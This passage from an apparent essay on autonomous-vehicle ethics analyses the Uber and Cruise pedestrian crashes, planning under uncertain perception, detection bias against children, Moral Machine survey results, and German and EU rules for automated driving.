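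The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Uber had made her the main safeguard in an emergency and had switched off Volvo's own automatic braking to avoid radar interference.

Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, accounted for the possibility of pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and braked without the delay. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, where a needless stop is less dangerous.

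### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the robotaxi then classified the crash as a side impact and pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. That is a reason to be careful with the firm's account of the companies' conduct. The technical findings are easier to believe because they are mostly unflattering to Cruise's software.

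Unlike Uber's car, the robotaxi classified the woman correctly and tracked her for about 35 seconds, until shortly after the Nissan hit her. Its planner checked whether her path or the Nissan's might cross the robotaxi's, but not whether the Nissan might hit her, although she had stopped in its lane.

When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was travelling at 17.6 mph and was 2.9 seconds from hitting her too. At that speed, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared can stop within about 5 metres, so a planner that had predicted the first collision could probably have prevented the second. This is a demanding standard, and a human driver might well have hit her. Exponent cites research in which drivers took two to three seconds to respond to unexpected hazards at night.

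The dragging is harder to excuse. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors behind it: the software failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and had the wrong position for the car itself. Cruise had designed several fallbacks, from pulling over to stopping quickly in the lane. Pulling over is a reasonable minimal-risk manoeuvre after a minor side impact because it clears the road for others, but the software chose it as though a side impact were certain.

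The car should have stayed still even if there was only a small chance that someone was underneath it. Suppose, using invented figures, that moving off with a person underneath causes a harm of 0.9, while staying in the lane creates a risk of 0.005 from traffic behind. Staying is then better whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds about 0.6%. The software had good evidence that the chance was much higher, since it had tracked a pedestrian for half a minute and no longer knew where she was. Detecting no one under the car would be evidence that she wasn't there only if the sensors could have detected her there.

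The car would have done just as well with a plain rule not to move after any collision until everyone who had been nearby was accounted for. It would have obeyed that rule without estimating any probability, which is a point in favour of rules, but somebody would have had to think of the rule beforehand.

### One doubtful object

Both cars acted on a single reading of the scene. An example with invented figures shows how the three approaches differ when the software assigns probabilities to different readings. Suppose a detector gives an object ahead a 10% chance of being a child and a 90% chance of being harmless, such as a plastic bag. If it is a child, keeping the same speed leads to a collision with probability 0.5 and harm 0.6. Braking hard avoids the object but creates a risk of 0.005 from the car behind.

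The risk of keeping speed is

0.10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03

which is six times the risk of braking. Now suppose the detector is badly calibrated and reports 1% for objects that turn out to be children 10% of the time. The calculated risk of keeping speed falls to 0.003, although the true risk is still 0.03.

| Planner | Detector reports 10% | Detector wrongly reports 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Rule applied to the likeliest class | drives on | drives on |
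| Risk planner | brakes | drives on |
| Rule triggered at a 1% chance of a child | brakes | brakes |
| Learned planner | depends on its training | depends on its training |

A rule such as "never endanger a child" has no effect if the software considers only the object's most likely class, which here is a bag. The Munich planner, as published, has the same weakness.

A risk planner that uses the whole belief does better, but only as long as the belief is roughly right. It brakes if the reported chance *q* of a child satisfies

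q × 0.5 × 0.6 > 0.005

so the break-even point is about 1.7%. The planner can therefore tolerate a detector that understates a true 10% by a factor of six.

The chance-constraint fix for ranked rules, which triggers at 1%, tolerates a tenfold underestimate by the detector. It is therefore safer in the example, though by less than it appears from the table. If the detector reports 0.1%, or misses the object entirely, the car drives on under either method.

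The rule also leads to more false stops. When the detector's 1% estimate is correct, 99 out of 100 stops are for harmless objects, and each stop creates a risk of 0.005 to avoid one of 0.003. Uber suppressed braking because it was also worried about false alarms, but it mistakenly delayed the brakes in every emergency instead of considering how likely and serious each hazard was.

### Calibration as the crux

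Among objects that the detector gives a 1% chance of being a child, the rule does better than the risk planner if more than about 1.7% really are children. A company can measure this by collecting objects the detector rated at 1% and having people check how many were children. About 900 objects would be enough to tell 1% from 1.7% with reasonable confidence. The company would need another 900 for each condition that might affect the detector differently, such as dusk, heavy rain or low sun.

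If the company finds an error, it can correct the probabilities, and the risk planner will then brake as well. The case for a cautious trigger is therefore strongest for errors that nobody has measured. Supporters of risk planning can answer that engineers could build a margin into the probabilities, for example by multiplying every reported chance of a child by five. That would work, but somebody would have to choose and defend the margin, as with any other threshold.

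Learned planners are harder to predict. An imitation learner copies recordings of human drivers, who usually had a better view than the sensors and could tell that the object was a bag. Suppose 90% of drivers in such scenes kept their speed of 10 metres per second and 10% stopped. A planner that must choose a single speed and minimises the average absolute difference from the drivers' speeds will stay at 10 metres per second. If it minimises the average squared difference, it will slow only to about 9 metres per second, which would not protect a child if the object were one.

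Training with rewards can avoid this. If the simulator reproduces the detector's mistakes and the reward heavily penalises hitting a child, the policy can learn to brake for objects that look harmless but sometimes aren't. It might also learn patterns in the mistakes that no engineer has noticed. But this works only if the simulated mistakes resemble real ones. Li and Okhrin assumed reliable perception when they trained EthicAR.

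One advantage of an end-to-end network is that it doesn't have to reduce each object to a single label before planning, so it needn't lose track of a pedestrian's past movement each time a label changes. But if one large network made an error like Uber's, investigators might have no record like the sequence of labels that let them trace Uber's error second by second.

### Passing class uncertainty to the planner

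Direct evidence on whether it helps to pass perception's uncertainty on to later stages is recent. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compares two neural networks that predict where other road users will go. They share the same basic design, but Trajectron++ receives only positions and movements, while HAICU also receives the probability of each class.

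Both networks fed the same planner, which had to keep the probability of a collision below a limit. The researchers tested them on nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded drives, in which other vehicles reacted to the car. They also tested a baseline that predicted everyone would keep their current speed and direction. The overall score combines progress, comfort and safety, and higher is better.

| Predictor | Score, planning 3 seconds ahead | Score, planning 8 seconds ahead | Time to collision, 8 seconds ahead |
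|---|---|---|---|
| HAICU (takes in class probabilities) | 0.72 | 0.79 | 2.5 s |
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 | 0.55 | 1.2 s |
| Constant speed and direction | 0.70 | 0.72 | 1.7 s |

HAICU did much better than Trajectron++ on long plans, although its predicted positions were less accurate on this dataset. It assigned more probability to what road users actually did, and its planner used the whole distribution instead of the single best guess. This supports using planners that act on beliefs, since a realistic spread of possibilities seems to help them more than a precise guess.

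However, the test doesn't show that class probabilities caused the improvement. nuPlan doesn't provide any, so HAICU could use them only during training, on a different dataset. The researchers also attribute HAICU's success to better calibration, but the calibration error they measured on the long plans was the same for both networks (0.13). HAICU's lead over the constant-speed baseline is also small enough that it could be due to chance. The result is encouraging, but the test needs to be repeated on data with real class probabilities.

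Shah and colleagues also changed the amount of uncertainty that HAICU passed on. Cutting the predicted variances to a third raised the score from 0.73 to 0.77, because the car made more progress, but the average time to collision fell from 3.2 to 2.4 seconds. Tripling the variances lowered the score to 0.64. Shah and colleagues conclude that HAICU is too cautious. Someone who gives safety margins more weight than they have in the benchmark could reasonably prefer the original setting, so the right amount of uncertainty can depend on a value judgement if the planner isn't perfectly calibrated.

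### People the sensors can't see

A detector can't report any probability for a person hidden behind a truck. Such blind spots are a common danger. In February 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco hit a cyclist who had been hidden by a delivery truck. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes this crash and two similar ones, and proposes a planner for places where the view is blocked.

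Their planner builds a tree of possible speeds over the next five seconds. It keeps a branch only if the branch meets two conditions:

1. The car avoids a collision if the visible traffic moves as predicted and nobody emerges.
2. At the end of each step, the car can still brake to a stop safely wherever hidden traffic might be, as long as that traffic obeys the rules of the road.

The method picks the remaining branch with the lowest cost in the expected case. The car can therefore drive efficiently while always keeping a safe way out. The method also accounts for the car seeing more as it moves, so it doesn't have to plan the whole drive around a vehicle that may never appear.

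Nyberg and colleagues tested the planner in a simulation of a road over the crest of a hill, where the car's view shrinks from 50 metres to 15. At the target speed of 15 metres per second, the car needs about 25 metres to stop. A version that ignored hidden traffic kept its speed and could not stop for a stationary vehicle beyond the crest. A version with a separate safety filter braked sharply at the last moment, whether or not a vehicle was there. The full planner slowed down early and smoothly, and stopped in time when it needed to.

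The comparison with the filter matters for learned planners because companies often add a layer of checks after them. This layer can prevent a crash, but if the planner doesn't account for the checks, the car will keep approaching blind spots too fast and then braking hard, which endangers whoever is behind.

The researchers simulated only one lane and one hill, and their guarantee depends on the car perfectly perceiving everything in view. It would not have helped in Tempe, where the woman was in plain view of the sensors. The researchers suggest treating the edges of the visible area as hidden to allow for errors, which is sensible but would make the car slower.

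It would also be very restrictive on a residential street. With the braking and delay in their simulation, a car that must be able to stop within 3 metres, in case a child runs out from behind a parked van, can drive at only about 10 mph. Few people would accept that speed on every street with parked cars, though many would welcome it outside a school. A planner for ordinary streets therefore has to estimate how likely it is that a child is hidden. A POMDP planner can do this in principle, unlike a planner that must have a safe response to every possibility.

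### Deciding which doubts matter

A busy street gives a detector hundreds of doubtful readings, and most of them make no difference to what the car should do. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, have the planner test this directly. Their system, SIGMA, runs on the car but can ask a larger AI model in the cloud to interpret a scene. Before it asks, it imagines several versions of the scene that fit the sensor data and plans a trajectory for each. It then estimates how much the answer would help:

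gain = average of (J_cautious − J_resolved) / J_cautious

*J*_cautious is the cost of the plan that treats doubtful objects as larger obstacles, and *J*_resolved is the cost of the plan the car would make without that doubt. If the two plans hardly differ, the car doesn't issue a query.

All of SIGMA's test drives took place in the CARLA simulator. On one route, it made two queries, compared with four under a fixed schedule, and finished sooner. In harder tests with two unfamiliar objects on the road, it completed nearly every run, and its success rate was more than 6% above that of the next best method.

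The formula mostly identifies needless caution. It starts from a cautious version of the scene and measures how much the trip would improve, so it may show no gain when an uncertain object is in fact dangerous. The measure covers deviation from the route, control effort and smoothness, but not harm to people. SIGMA also sends queries only about objects that the onboard detector has flagged as uncertain. In the final test, the detector flagged 61% of unfamiliar objects, down from 71% on the data that Chen and colleagues used to choose the threshold.

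The underlying idea is more useful when the calculation includes harm. In the example with the possible child, a perfect second look would let the car brake only if the child is real. If the detector reports a 10% chance of a child, the second look lowers the expected risk from 0.005 to 0.0005, a gain of 0.0045. If it wrongly reports 1%, the calculated risk falls from 0.003 to almost nothing, a gain of about 0.003. The planner would still value a second look at two-thirds as much, even though the detector understated the probability of a child tenfold.

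A planner that can slow down gently and take a second sensor reading is less sensitive to badly calibrated probabilities than one that must choose immediately between driving on and braking hard. This seems the best defence of risk planning against the objection that it relies too heavily on its probabilities. But the defence holds only if there is time for a second reading and that reading doesn't repeat the first one's error.

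### What a statistical guarantee covers

Engineers can also attach a guarantee to doubtful predictions by using conformal prediction. They compare a network's past predictions with what happened and find the margin of error that 95% of those predictions stayed within. They then draw a region of that size around each new prediction. If new traffic resembles the old, the region will contain the true position about 95% of the time, even if the network predicts poorly.

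Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, did this separately for different kinds of traffic in nuPlan. The regions mostly met their targets. Those with a 95% target contained the whole true path 95.8% of the time at intersections and 93.7% of the time in lane changes.

The 95% regions at intersections covered 1,312 square metres on average, about five tennis courts. A planner that had to avoid one around every road user could hardly enter a junction. Even with a target of 80%, the regions averaged 303 square metres, and by the researchers' own test the forecasts at intersections were reliable for only 1.1 of the 8 seconds they covered. In normal driving, they were reliable for 3.9 seconds.

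These figures are evidence against any approach that relies on long forecasts at junctions, whether it ranks rules or adds up risks. They favour planners that commit to very little and keep a safe way out, such as Nyberg and colleagues' design. A predicted region the size of five tennis courts, if it reflects the real uncertainty, is still more useful than a wrong path predicted with confidence, because it makes the planner slow down.

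A guarantee of this kind also holds only on average. Suppose 2% of road users are children, and the regions contain their true paths only 60% of the time. If the regions contain everyone else's true paths 95.7% of the time, the overall rate is still 95%, so the guarantee holds even though children get much less protection. The guarantee also covers only people the car has detected.

### Unequal detection

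Detectors miss some groups more often than others. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on real street images labelled by age, sex and skin tone. In the revised version, the detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. The original 2023 version also reported a gap of about 7.5 points between people with light and dark skin. The revision focuses on age, so the evidence for a general gap by skin tone looks weaker than early news coverage suggested.

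These were research detectors that worked from camera images, and the figures don't apply directly to cars on the road. Lidar and radar should depend much less on skin tone. Children are harder for every sensor to detect because a small body reflects less light and fewer radio waves, and is more easily hidden behind a parked car.

A planner that treats everyone equally can't correct for a perception system that misses some groups more often than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car detects 95% of adults and 85% of children in time to brake, and that the risk is 0.001 for a person it has detected and 0.05 for one it has missed. The average risk is then 0.00345 for an adult and 0.00835 for a child, even though the planner uses the same rules and weights for both.

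| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from cases where the car detects the person | 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095 | 0.85 × 0.001 = 0.00085 |
| Risk from cases where it doesn't | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 | 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075 |
| Total | 0.00345 | 0.00835 |

Children face about 2.4 times the risk that adults do, and nearly all of the difference comes from children the car fails to detect. Giving children priority in the planner therefore barely helps. Even if the car drove carefully enough to eliminate the risk to every child it detected, the total risk for children would still be 0.0075, more than twice the figure for adults.

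The same limit applies to a top-ranked rule about children, the Munich planner's equality term and Leben's maximin rule, since each compares only the people the system has detected. Leaving age and skin tone out of the planner's input, as Yoldas and colleagues suggest for language models, doesn't help either, because the inequality arises earlier, in perception.

Better training images of children would address the cause of missed detections. Engineers could also lower the detector's threshold for small figures and accept more false stops. They can also program the car to slow down for everyone near a school at the end of the day, on the assumption that undetected children are present. In learned systems, engineers who train perception and planning together can penalise the system for endangering a child it failed to detect, but they have to include enough such cases in the training and check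 the results by group.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

No study described here compares ranked rules, risk planning and learning when all three are given the same faulty perception. Shah and colleagues varied the predictor but used only one planner, Nyberg and colleagues studied one blind spot, and Shu and colleagues didn't test a planner. A direct comparison would give all three kinds of planner the same simulated car, the same streets and the same stream of detections.

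The detections should contain the mistakes real detectors make: people the detector misses, labels that keep changing, as in Tempe, objects that don't exist, and probabilities that are too low by a known factor. The researchers should let each team tune its planner on some kinds of error, then test it on kinds the team hasn't seen. Other road users must also react to the car, which they didn't do in the Munich test.

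The planners being compared would also have to be equally cautious, because one that brakes for everything will always hit fewer children. Each team should adjust its planner until all of them make false stops at the same rate when perception is good, for instance once every 1,000 kilometres. The researchers could then make perception gradually worse and record injuries, delays and false stops, with separate figures for children.

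Serious collisions are rare, so the experiment would have to be large. If one planner injures someone in 100 out of a million encounters and another does so in 150 out of a million, the difference is clear. With only 10,000 encounters each, the expected numbers would be 1 and 1.5, too few to tell which planner is safer.

Supporters of rules would have a strong case if injuries rose much faster under the risk planner than under the rule-based planner as the probabilities became less accurate. If correcting the probabilities with a few thousand checked examples removed the difference, the risk planner would be the better choice, since it makes fewer unnecessary stops. A learned planner that handled unfamiliar kinds of error would overcome the main objection to learning. When the detectors miss a child entirely, the three planners would probably perform similarly unless one had been programmed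 or trained to slow down where children are likely to be.

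## Who decides the ranking, the weights or the training data

Even if the detector never misses anyone, somebody has to decide how much a cyclist's safety should count against a passenger's. That judgement can be supplied as an order of rules, a set of weights or a choice of training examples. As bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, points out, a programmed judgement spreads to every car with similar software, whereas a human driver's affects only the people nearby.

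The judgement in training data is easy to overlook. An engineer who trains a planner on recordings from one city builds that city's driving habits into it, and two student raters supplied the values for the crash policy trained on human feedback.

### The Moral Machine

The largest attempt to ask the public is a website called the Moral Machine. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw a driverless car that was bound to kill one of two groups, and chose which group died by having the car stay on course or swerve. The groups differed in features such as the number of people, their ages and whether they were crossing legally.

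*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the strength of each of the nine preferences, measured as the difference between the two groups' chances of being spared.

| Preference for sparing | Strength |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally over people crossing illegally | 0.35 |
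| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Whoever survives if the car stays on course | 0.06 |

A strength of 0.49 means that visitors spared the young in roughly three out of four choices. Visitors' own age, sex, income, education, politics and religion made little difference and never reversed a preference.

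Nationality mattered more. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries into a Western cluster (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern one (including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and a Southern one (Latin America, France and some places with French influence). The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. An international standard is still possible despite these differences, since each country can refine a shared rulebook.

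There are good reasons not to program the results into cars. Visitors chose to take part, and Valley News reports that they were mostly younger men. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers shouldn't treat the data as the final word, but argue that the match between the clusters and known cultural differences is a sign that the data are reliable. The match suggests that people answered sincerely, but it doesn't show what older people, or people without internet access, would have chosen.

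The scenarios also removed all uncertainty about who everyone was and who would die. Awad and colleagues call this technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. Hölzer adds that current systems can't reliably detect age, sex or social status, and can't always count the people in front of them. A car can easily tell whether someone is a pedestrian or its own passenger, and whether it is swerving, but the survey gives planners the least guidance on these distinctions because they produced the two weakest preferences in the table.

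The format may also have created some of the preferences, because visitors couldn't tell the car to ignore a feature. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) found that 87.7% of people saved the women when they had to choose between men and women, but 97.9% of another group chose to treat both equally when they had that option. That option didn't mention killing, which made it sound kinder than the alternatives. In a second study with more balanced wording, 61.1% still wanted the car to ignore age.

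The Moral Machine team replied that more than half a million visitors had used sliders to correct their results, and that the preference for the young remained strong. Only the preference for people of high social status was replaced by a preference for equal treatment. But each slider started at the position implied by the visitor's earlier answers, and Paulo and colleagues suspect people didn't want to contradict themselves.

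Researchers disagree about what the second study found. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair report that 81.6% of its participants preferred to save the larger group and 17.9% preferred equal treatment, but Hölzer thinks they swapped the two figures. The published article seems to support Paulo and Kirchmair's reading. Bigman and Gray say lawfulness was the only substantial change from their first study, in which 60% chose the larger group.

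### Fair cars and their buyers

People may also approve of a car that they wouldn't buy. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys in the United States for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015). In one survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, but in another, 23% approved of the sacrifice if it would save just one pedestrian.

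Participants then rated how likely they were to buy such a car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and a family member to save more people, and 50 for one that would always protect them. Most opposed a law requiring the first kind. The median likelihood of buying a car was 21 with such a law and 59 without it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays a safer technology.

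They call this a social dilemma because everyone benefits when other people choose fair cars but has a reason not to choose one themselves. The invented figures for the car between the cyclist and the lorry illustrate this. Suppose people cycle as often as they ride in driverless cars, and each owner chooses whether their car protects its passenger or minimises total risk. The table gives one person's risk as a passenger plus their risk as a cyclist, per billion passes in each role.

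| | Other cars protect their passengers | Other cars minimise total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Own car protects its passenger | 16 + 120 = 136 | 16 + 30 = 46 |
| Own car minimises total risk | 80 + 120 = 200 | 80 + 30 = 110 |

The selfish setting lowers an owner's risk by 64 whatever other owners do. But if everyone chooses it, everyone's risk is 136 instead of 110.

The legal scholar Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues proposed an "ethical knob" that would let owners choose a setting between altruistic and selfish. The knob respects personal choice, and some owners would certainly choose to protect others. But it has a serious problem, which is that cyclists have no say in the setting of the car behind them. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer who knowingly picks a setting is to blame for the harm it causes. Liability might discourage selfish settings, but it would be hard to prove in court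 that a setting that slightly raised the risk on thousands of trips caused a particular collision.

The purchase figures are weaker evidence against fair planning in general. Passengers in robotaxis don't buy the car, and someone who refuses to die for ten strangers might still accept an extra risk of 64 in a billion.

### What official bodies demand

In Germany, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister, drew up 20 rules. Under these rules, regulators should license automated cars only if the cars are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Cars should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. When danger is unavoidable, they should protect human life before animals and property. The commission also says that nobody can program a choice between one human life and another in a way that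 is beyond ethical question.

Rule 9 is the most disputed. In unavoidable accidents, it strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, yet allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These provisions are compatible if the ban on offsetting forbids sacrificing a particular person, while general programming means a policy, fixed in advance, that lowers risk overall. On this reading, a planner may minimise total risk in ordinary traffic but isn't always allowed to in an emergency, because the same rule prohibits people who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who aren't involved. Gerdes argues similarly against swerving into a driver who was obeying the law.

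The ban on personal features applies only to unavoidable accidents, so a car can still slow down near a school or give a wheelchair user more time to cross. The ban conflicts with the strong preference among Moral Machine participants for sparing the young, and Awad and colleagues predict a public backlash when a car sacrifices a child. But Bigman and Gray's results suggest that many people would accept the ban. Germany wrote a similar ban into law in 2021. According to Hölzer, the law puts human life first and forbids weighing one life against another by personal characteristics.

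The European Commission set up its own expert group in 2019. The group's report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), makes 20 recommendations on road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility, with separate advice for groups such as manufacturers and policymakers (AIhub, *Ethics of connected and automated vehicles*, 2020). The group accepts that cars may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as everyone else. It wants a car's behaviour in a dilemma to follow from the way the car distributes risk all the time, and it doesn't prescribe whom the car should hit. This approach favours risk planners over special rules for emergencies.

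### Comparing the deciders

Experts can account for technical limits and notice contradictions that a survey would miss. But the German commission's 14 members included a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research and the president of the country's largest motoring club, and nobody from an organisation for pedestrians or cyclists. In the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, one member, the ethicist Christoph Lütge, says that "programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". Yet none of the 20 rules sets a weight or a passing distance, so programmers still decide most of how a car behaves around a cyclist.

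Legislators have the authority that experts lack, but they depend on majority support. Based on the figures in the table above, anyone who is the passenger in more than about 58% of these encounters is safer if all cars favor their own passengers. A majority made up of motorists could therefore vote for cars that endanger a minority made up of cyclists.

The people at risk know best what a close pass feels like. But some of them are children, and a group that faces the danger without the delays that caution causes might demand more caution than is reasonable. Legislators should probably set the limits after hearing from the people most at risk, and treat surveys as evidence instead of votes. Owners could still choose how gently their car accelerates, but not how much danger it creates for others.

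### Must the public decide?

In *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Paulo and Kirchmair argue that "we the people have to decide" whom cars should save. The philosopher John Harris had mocked the Moral Machine as the moral equivalent of asking people whether they would prefer the world to be flat. Paulo and colleagues reply that both majorities and philosophers can be wrong. They cite a study that found no evidence that expertise makes moral judgements less sensitive to the order or wording of questions. They also point out that regulators, unlike a person deciding quickly in a single emergency, make general rules for situations that are very likely to occur.

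Paulo and Kirchmair don't want to follow every majority. They would be reluctant to count a vote to save the elderly if 70% of the population were elderly. In the book, they support a policy more strongly the better it fits both public preferences and established moral theories, and they use human rights to break ties. Surveys conflict on whether age should matter. Kantian ethics forbids distinguishing between people by age and utilitarian ethics might favour the young, so the right to equal treatment breaks the tie against using age.

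Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote as a doctoral researcher, accepts that the public should have a say but objects that the book's questions for the public are the wrong ones. Paulo and Kirchmair set probabilities aside when they defend trolley cases, then tell lawmakers that probabilities matter. Hölzer wants policymakers to rely on studies that reflect what cars can detect, and to decide how much unequal treatment to accept when it comes from technical limits, such as the difficulty of detecting small children.

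Hölzer's main proposal is that a car about to crash should brake instead of swerving. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, already allows evasive action only under three conditions:

1. It is at least as safe as braking, for the people in the car and for others.
2. It doesn't cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path.
3. It doesn't force a vehicle in the other lane to brake unmanageably hard.

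Swerving takes the car towards people it may not have detected, and they may react unpredictably. Hölzer argues that braking also fits the book's own rules, which include reducing risk, respecting traffic law and interfering as little as possible.

This is a convincing default for emergencies. It doesn't require the car to count or classify anyone, and in Tempe even late, hard braking would have greatly reduced the impact speed. But it needs exceptions. If braking alone would not prevent the crash, the car should move into an adjacent lane that it can confirm is empty. The default also barely affects ordinary driving, because braking doesn't settle how much room a car should give a cyclist while overtaking, or how it should position itself between the cyclist and the lorry. The public therefore has more to decide about everyday risk than Paulo and Kirchmair suppose, and less about dilemmas.

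### Equal weights in the Delft framework

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried giving each party a say in everyday driving decisions. They start from meaningful human control, the principle that a machine should respond to the reasons of the people it affects and that someone informed should be answerable for what it does. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) turns the first requirement into a score. It cites Kirchmair and Paulo's criticism of the Munich planner as a reason to make such trade-offs more transparent.

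Their test comes from a real case in which a Tesla stayed behind a cyclist on a road where overtaking was illegal. In the simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h, the limit is 30 km/h and the oncoming lane is empty. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or keep following. A policymaker cares about the line, a driver about time, and the cyclist about safety and comfort. The score of a trajectory is

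S = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃)

where each *w* is a party's weight and each *F* is that party's satisfaction, from 0 to 1, averaged over time. With equal weights, the closest pass scored highest and following scored lowest.

The reason lies in the formulas for satisfaction. Each starts at 1 and falls once the car passes a threshold:

- Policymaker: e^(−0.2 × metres over the line)
- Driver: e^(−0.2 × seconds of following beyond the driver's patience)
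- Cyclist: e^(−0.2 × metres inside the safety distance) × e^(−0.2 × seconds of following beyond the cyclist's tolerance)

A car that is one metre closer lowers the cyclist's satisfaction by 18%, and so does a car that follows for one second longer. No formula includes the probability of a collision or how severe the injuries would be.

A simplified example with invented thresholds reproduces the result. The car follows a cyclist for 5 seconds at the edge of a 10-metre safety distance, after which both the driver and the cyclist lose patience. The car then either passes the cyclist in 4 seconds, keeping a constant gap, or continues following until 20 seconds are up.

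| Average satisfaction | Close pass (0.5 m gap, 0.5 m over the line) | Wide pass (2 m gap, 2 m over the line) | Keep following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Driver | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Cyclist | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The wide pass gives the cyclist another 1.5 metres but raises the cyclist's satisfaction by less than 0.01, because the pass is short and the formula makes satisfaction rise only slowly with distance. The wide pass also lowers the policymaker's satisfaction by almost 0.05, so the close pass ranks higher. Following the cyclist ranks last because the delay counts twice, once for the driver and once for the cyclist.

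Even with equal weights, small changes to the formulas can change which option ranks first. If the law allowed drivers to cross the line to pass such a slow cyclist, as British law does, the policymaker would be fully satisfied in every case and the wide pass would narrowly rank first. If the cyclist's satisfaction depended only on the smallest gap, following would score 0.83 and both passes about 0.69.

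Equal weights therefore treat everyone equally only if a loss of 0.1 means as much to one party as to another, and whoever writes the formulas has to judge whether it does. The balance also depends on which parties are counted. Adding an impatient passenger as a fourth party would raise the combined weight of the people in the car from a third of the total to a half.

The factor *B* is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone. It equals 1 when the weights are equal, shrinks as they diverge and reaches 0 if any party has a weight of 0. But *B* depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number and can't change which trajectory scores best. It mainly makes equal weights look better than other weights.

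Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is a key limitation and that their framework doesn't determine which weights are right. They also acknowledge that their formulas may not match what people care about, and that a high score is not an endorsement of breaking the law. The framework's strength is that it makes such choices open to criticism. For example, a cyclist who reads the formula can object that a metre of space is worth far more than a second of being followed.

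### Asking people about risk

Researchers could base such exchange rates on evidence by asking people about risks instead of certain deaths. Azim Shariff, one of the Moral Machine's creators, told Inside Science that driverless cars will constantly shift risk from some people to others. In a study by Krügel and his co-author, which is a step toward such evidence, participants accepted some risk for the benefit of others.

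A more useful survey would measure how much risk people would accept. Moving the car towards the lorry adds 64 in a billion to the passenger's risk and takes 90 in a billion off the cyclist's. Respondents would judge this trade without knowing whether they will be the passenger or the cyclist. If they accept it but refuse one that adds 100 to the passenger's risk to take 90 off the cyclist's, they support minimising total risk. If they accept both, they want extra protection for cyclists, and if they refuse both, they want priority for passengers. Few people can picture risks this small, so the researchers should describe how many collisions of each kind a whole fleet would have. They could also ask cyclists how many seconds they would accept being followed in exchange for another half metre of space.

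The answers would show which weights people would accept, and whether their refusal to buy self-sacrificing cars extends to small risks. Researchers should report the answers separately for people who mostly drive and people who mostly walk or cycle. If the two groups disagree, the average will largely reflect how many of each took part, and legislators will have to settle the conflict.

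## What can be checked before and after deployment

Once legislators have set limits on risk, regulators need evidence that cars stay within them. A mathematical proof covers every choice a program can make, provided its inputs are correct. Tests cover the scenarios that testers chose. Crash records show what happened on real roads, but mostly as averages, and they exist only after people have been exposed to the danger.

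The evidence a company can offer depends on how it built the planner. Dennis and Fisher could check Ethan's choices exhaustively because the component that makes those choices is small. Nobody can check a network with billions of adjustable numbers that way, so companies with learned planners rely on tests and on their record. Much of the dispute between supporters of rules and supporters of learning is about whether this evidence is enough.

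### The ScenicRules benchmark

A test can apply ranked rules to any planner, learned or not, because it needs only a record of how everyone moved. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, built a benchmark of this kind on the rulebook idea. It has 19 rules in seven groups:

| Group | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical | Prevent direct danger to road users |
| Road compliance | Keep to the structure of the road |
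| Safety-enhancing | Make traffic safer, even if a breach does no immediate harm |
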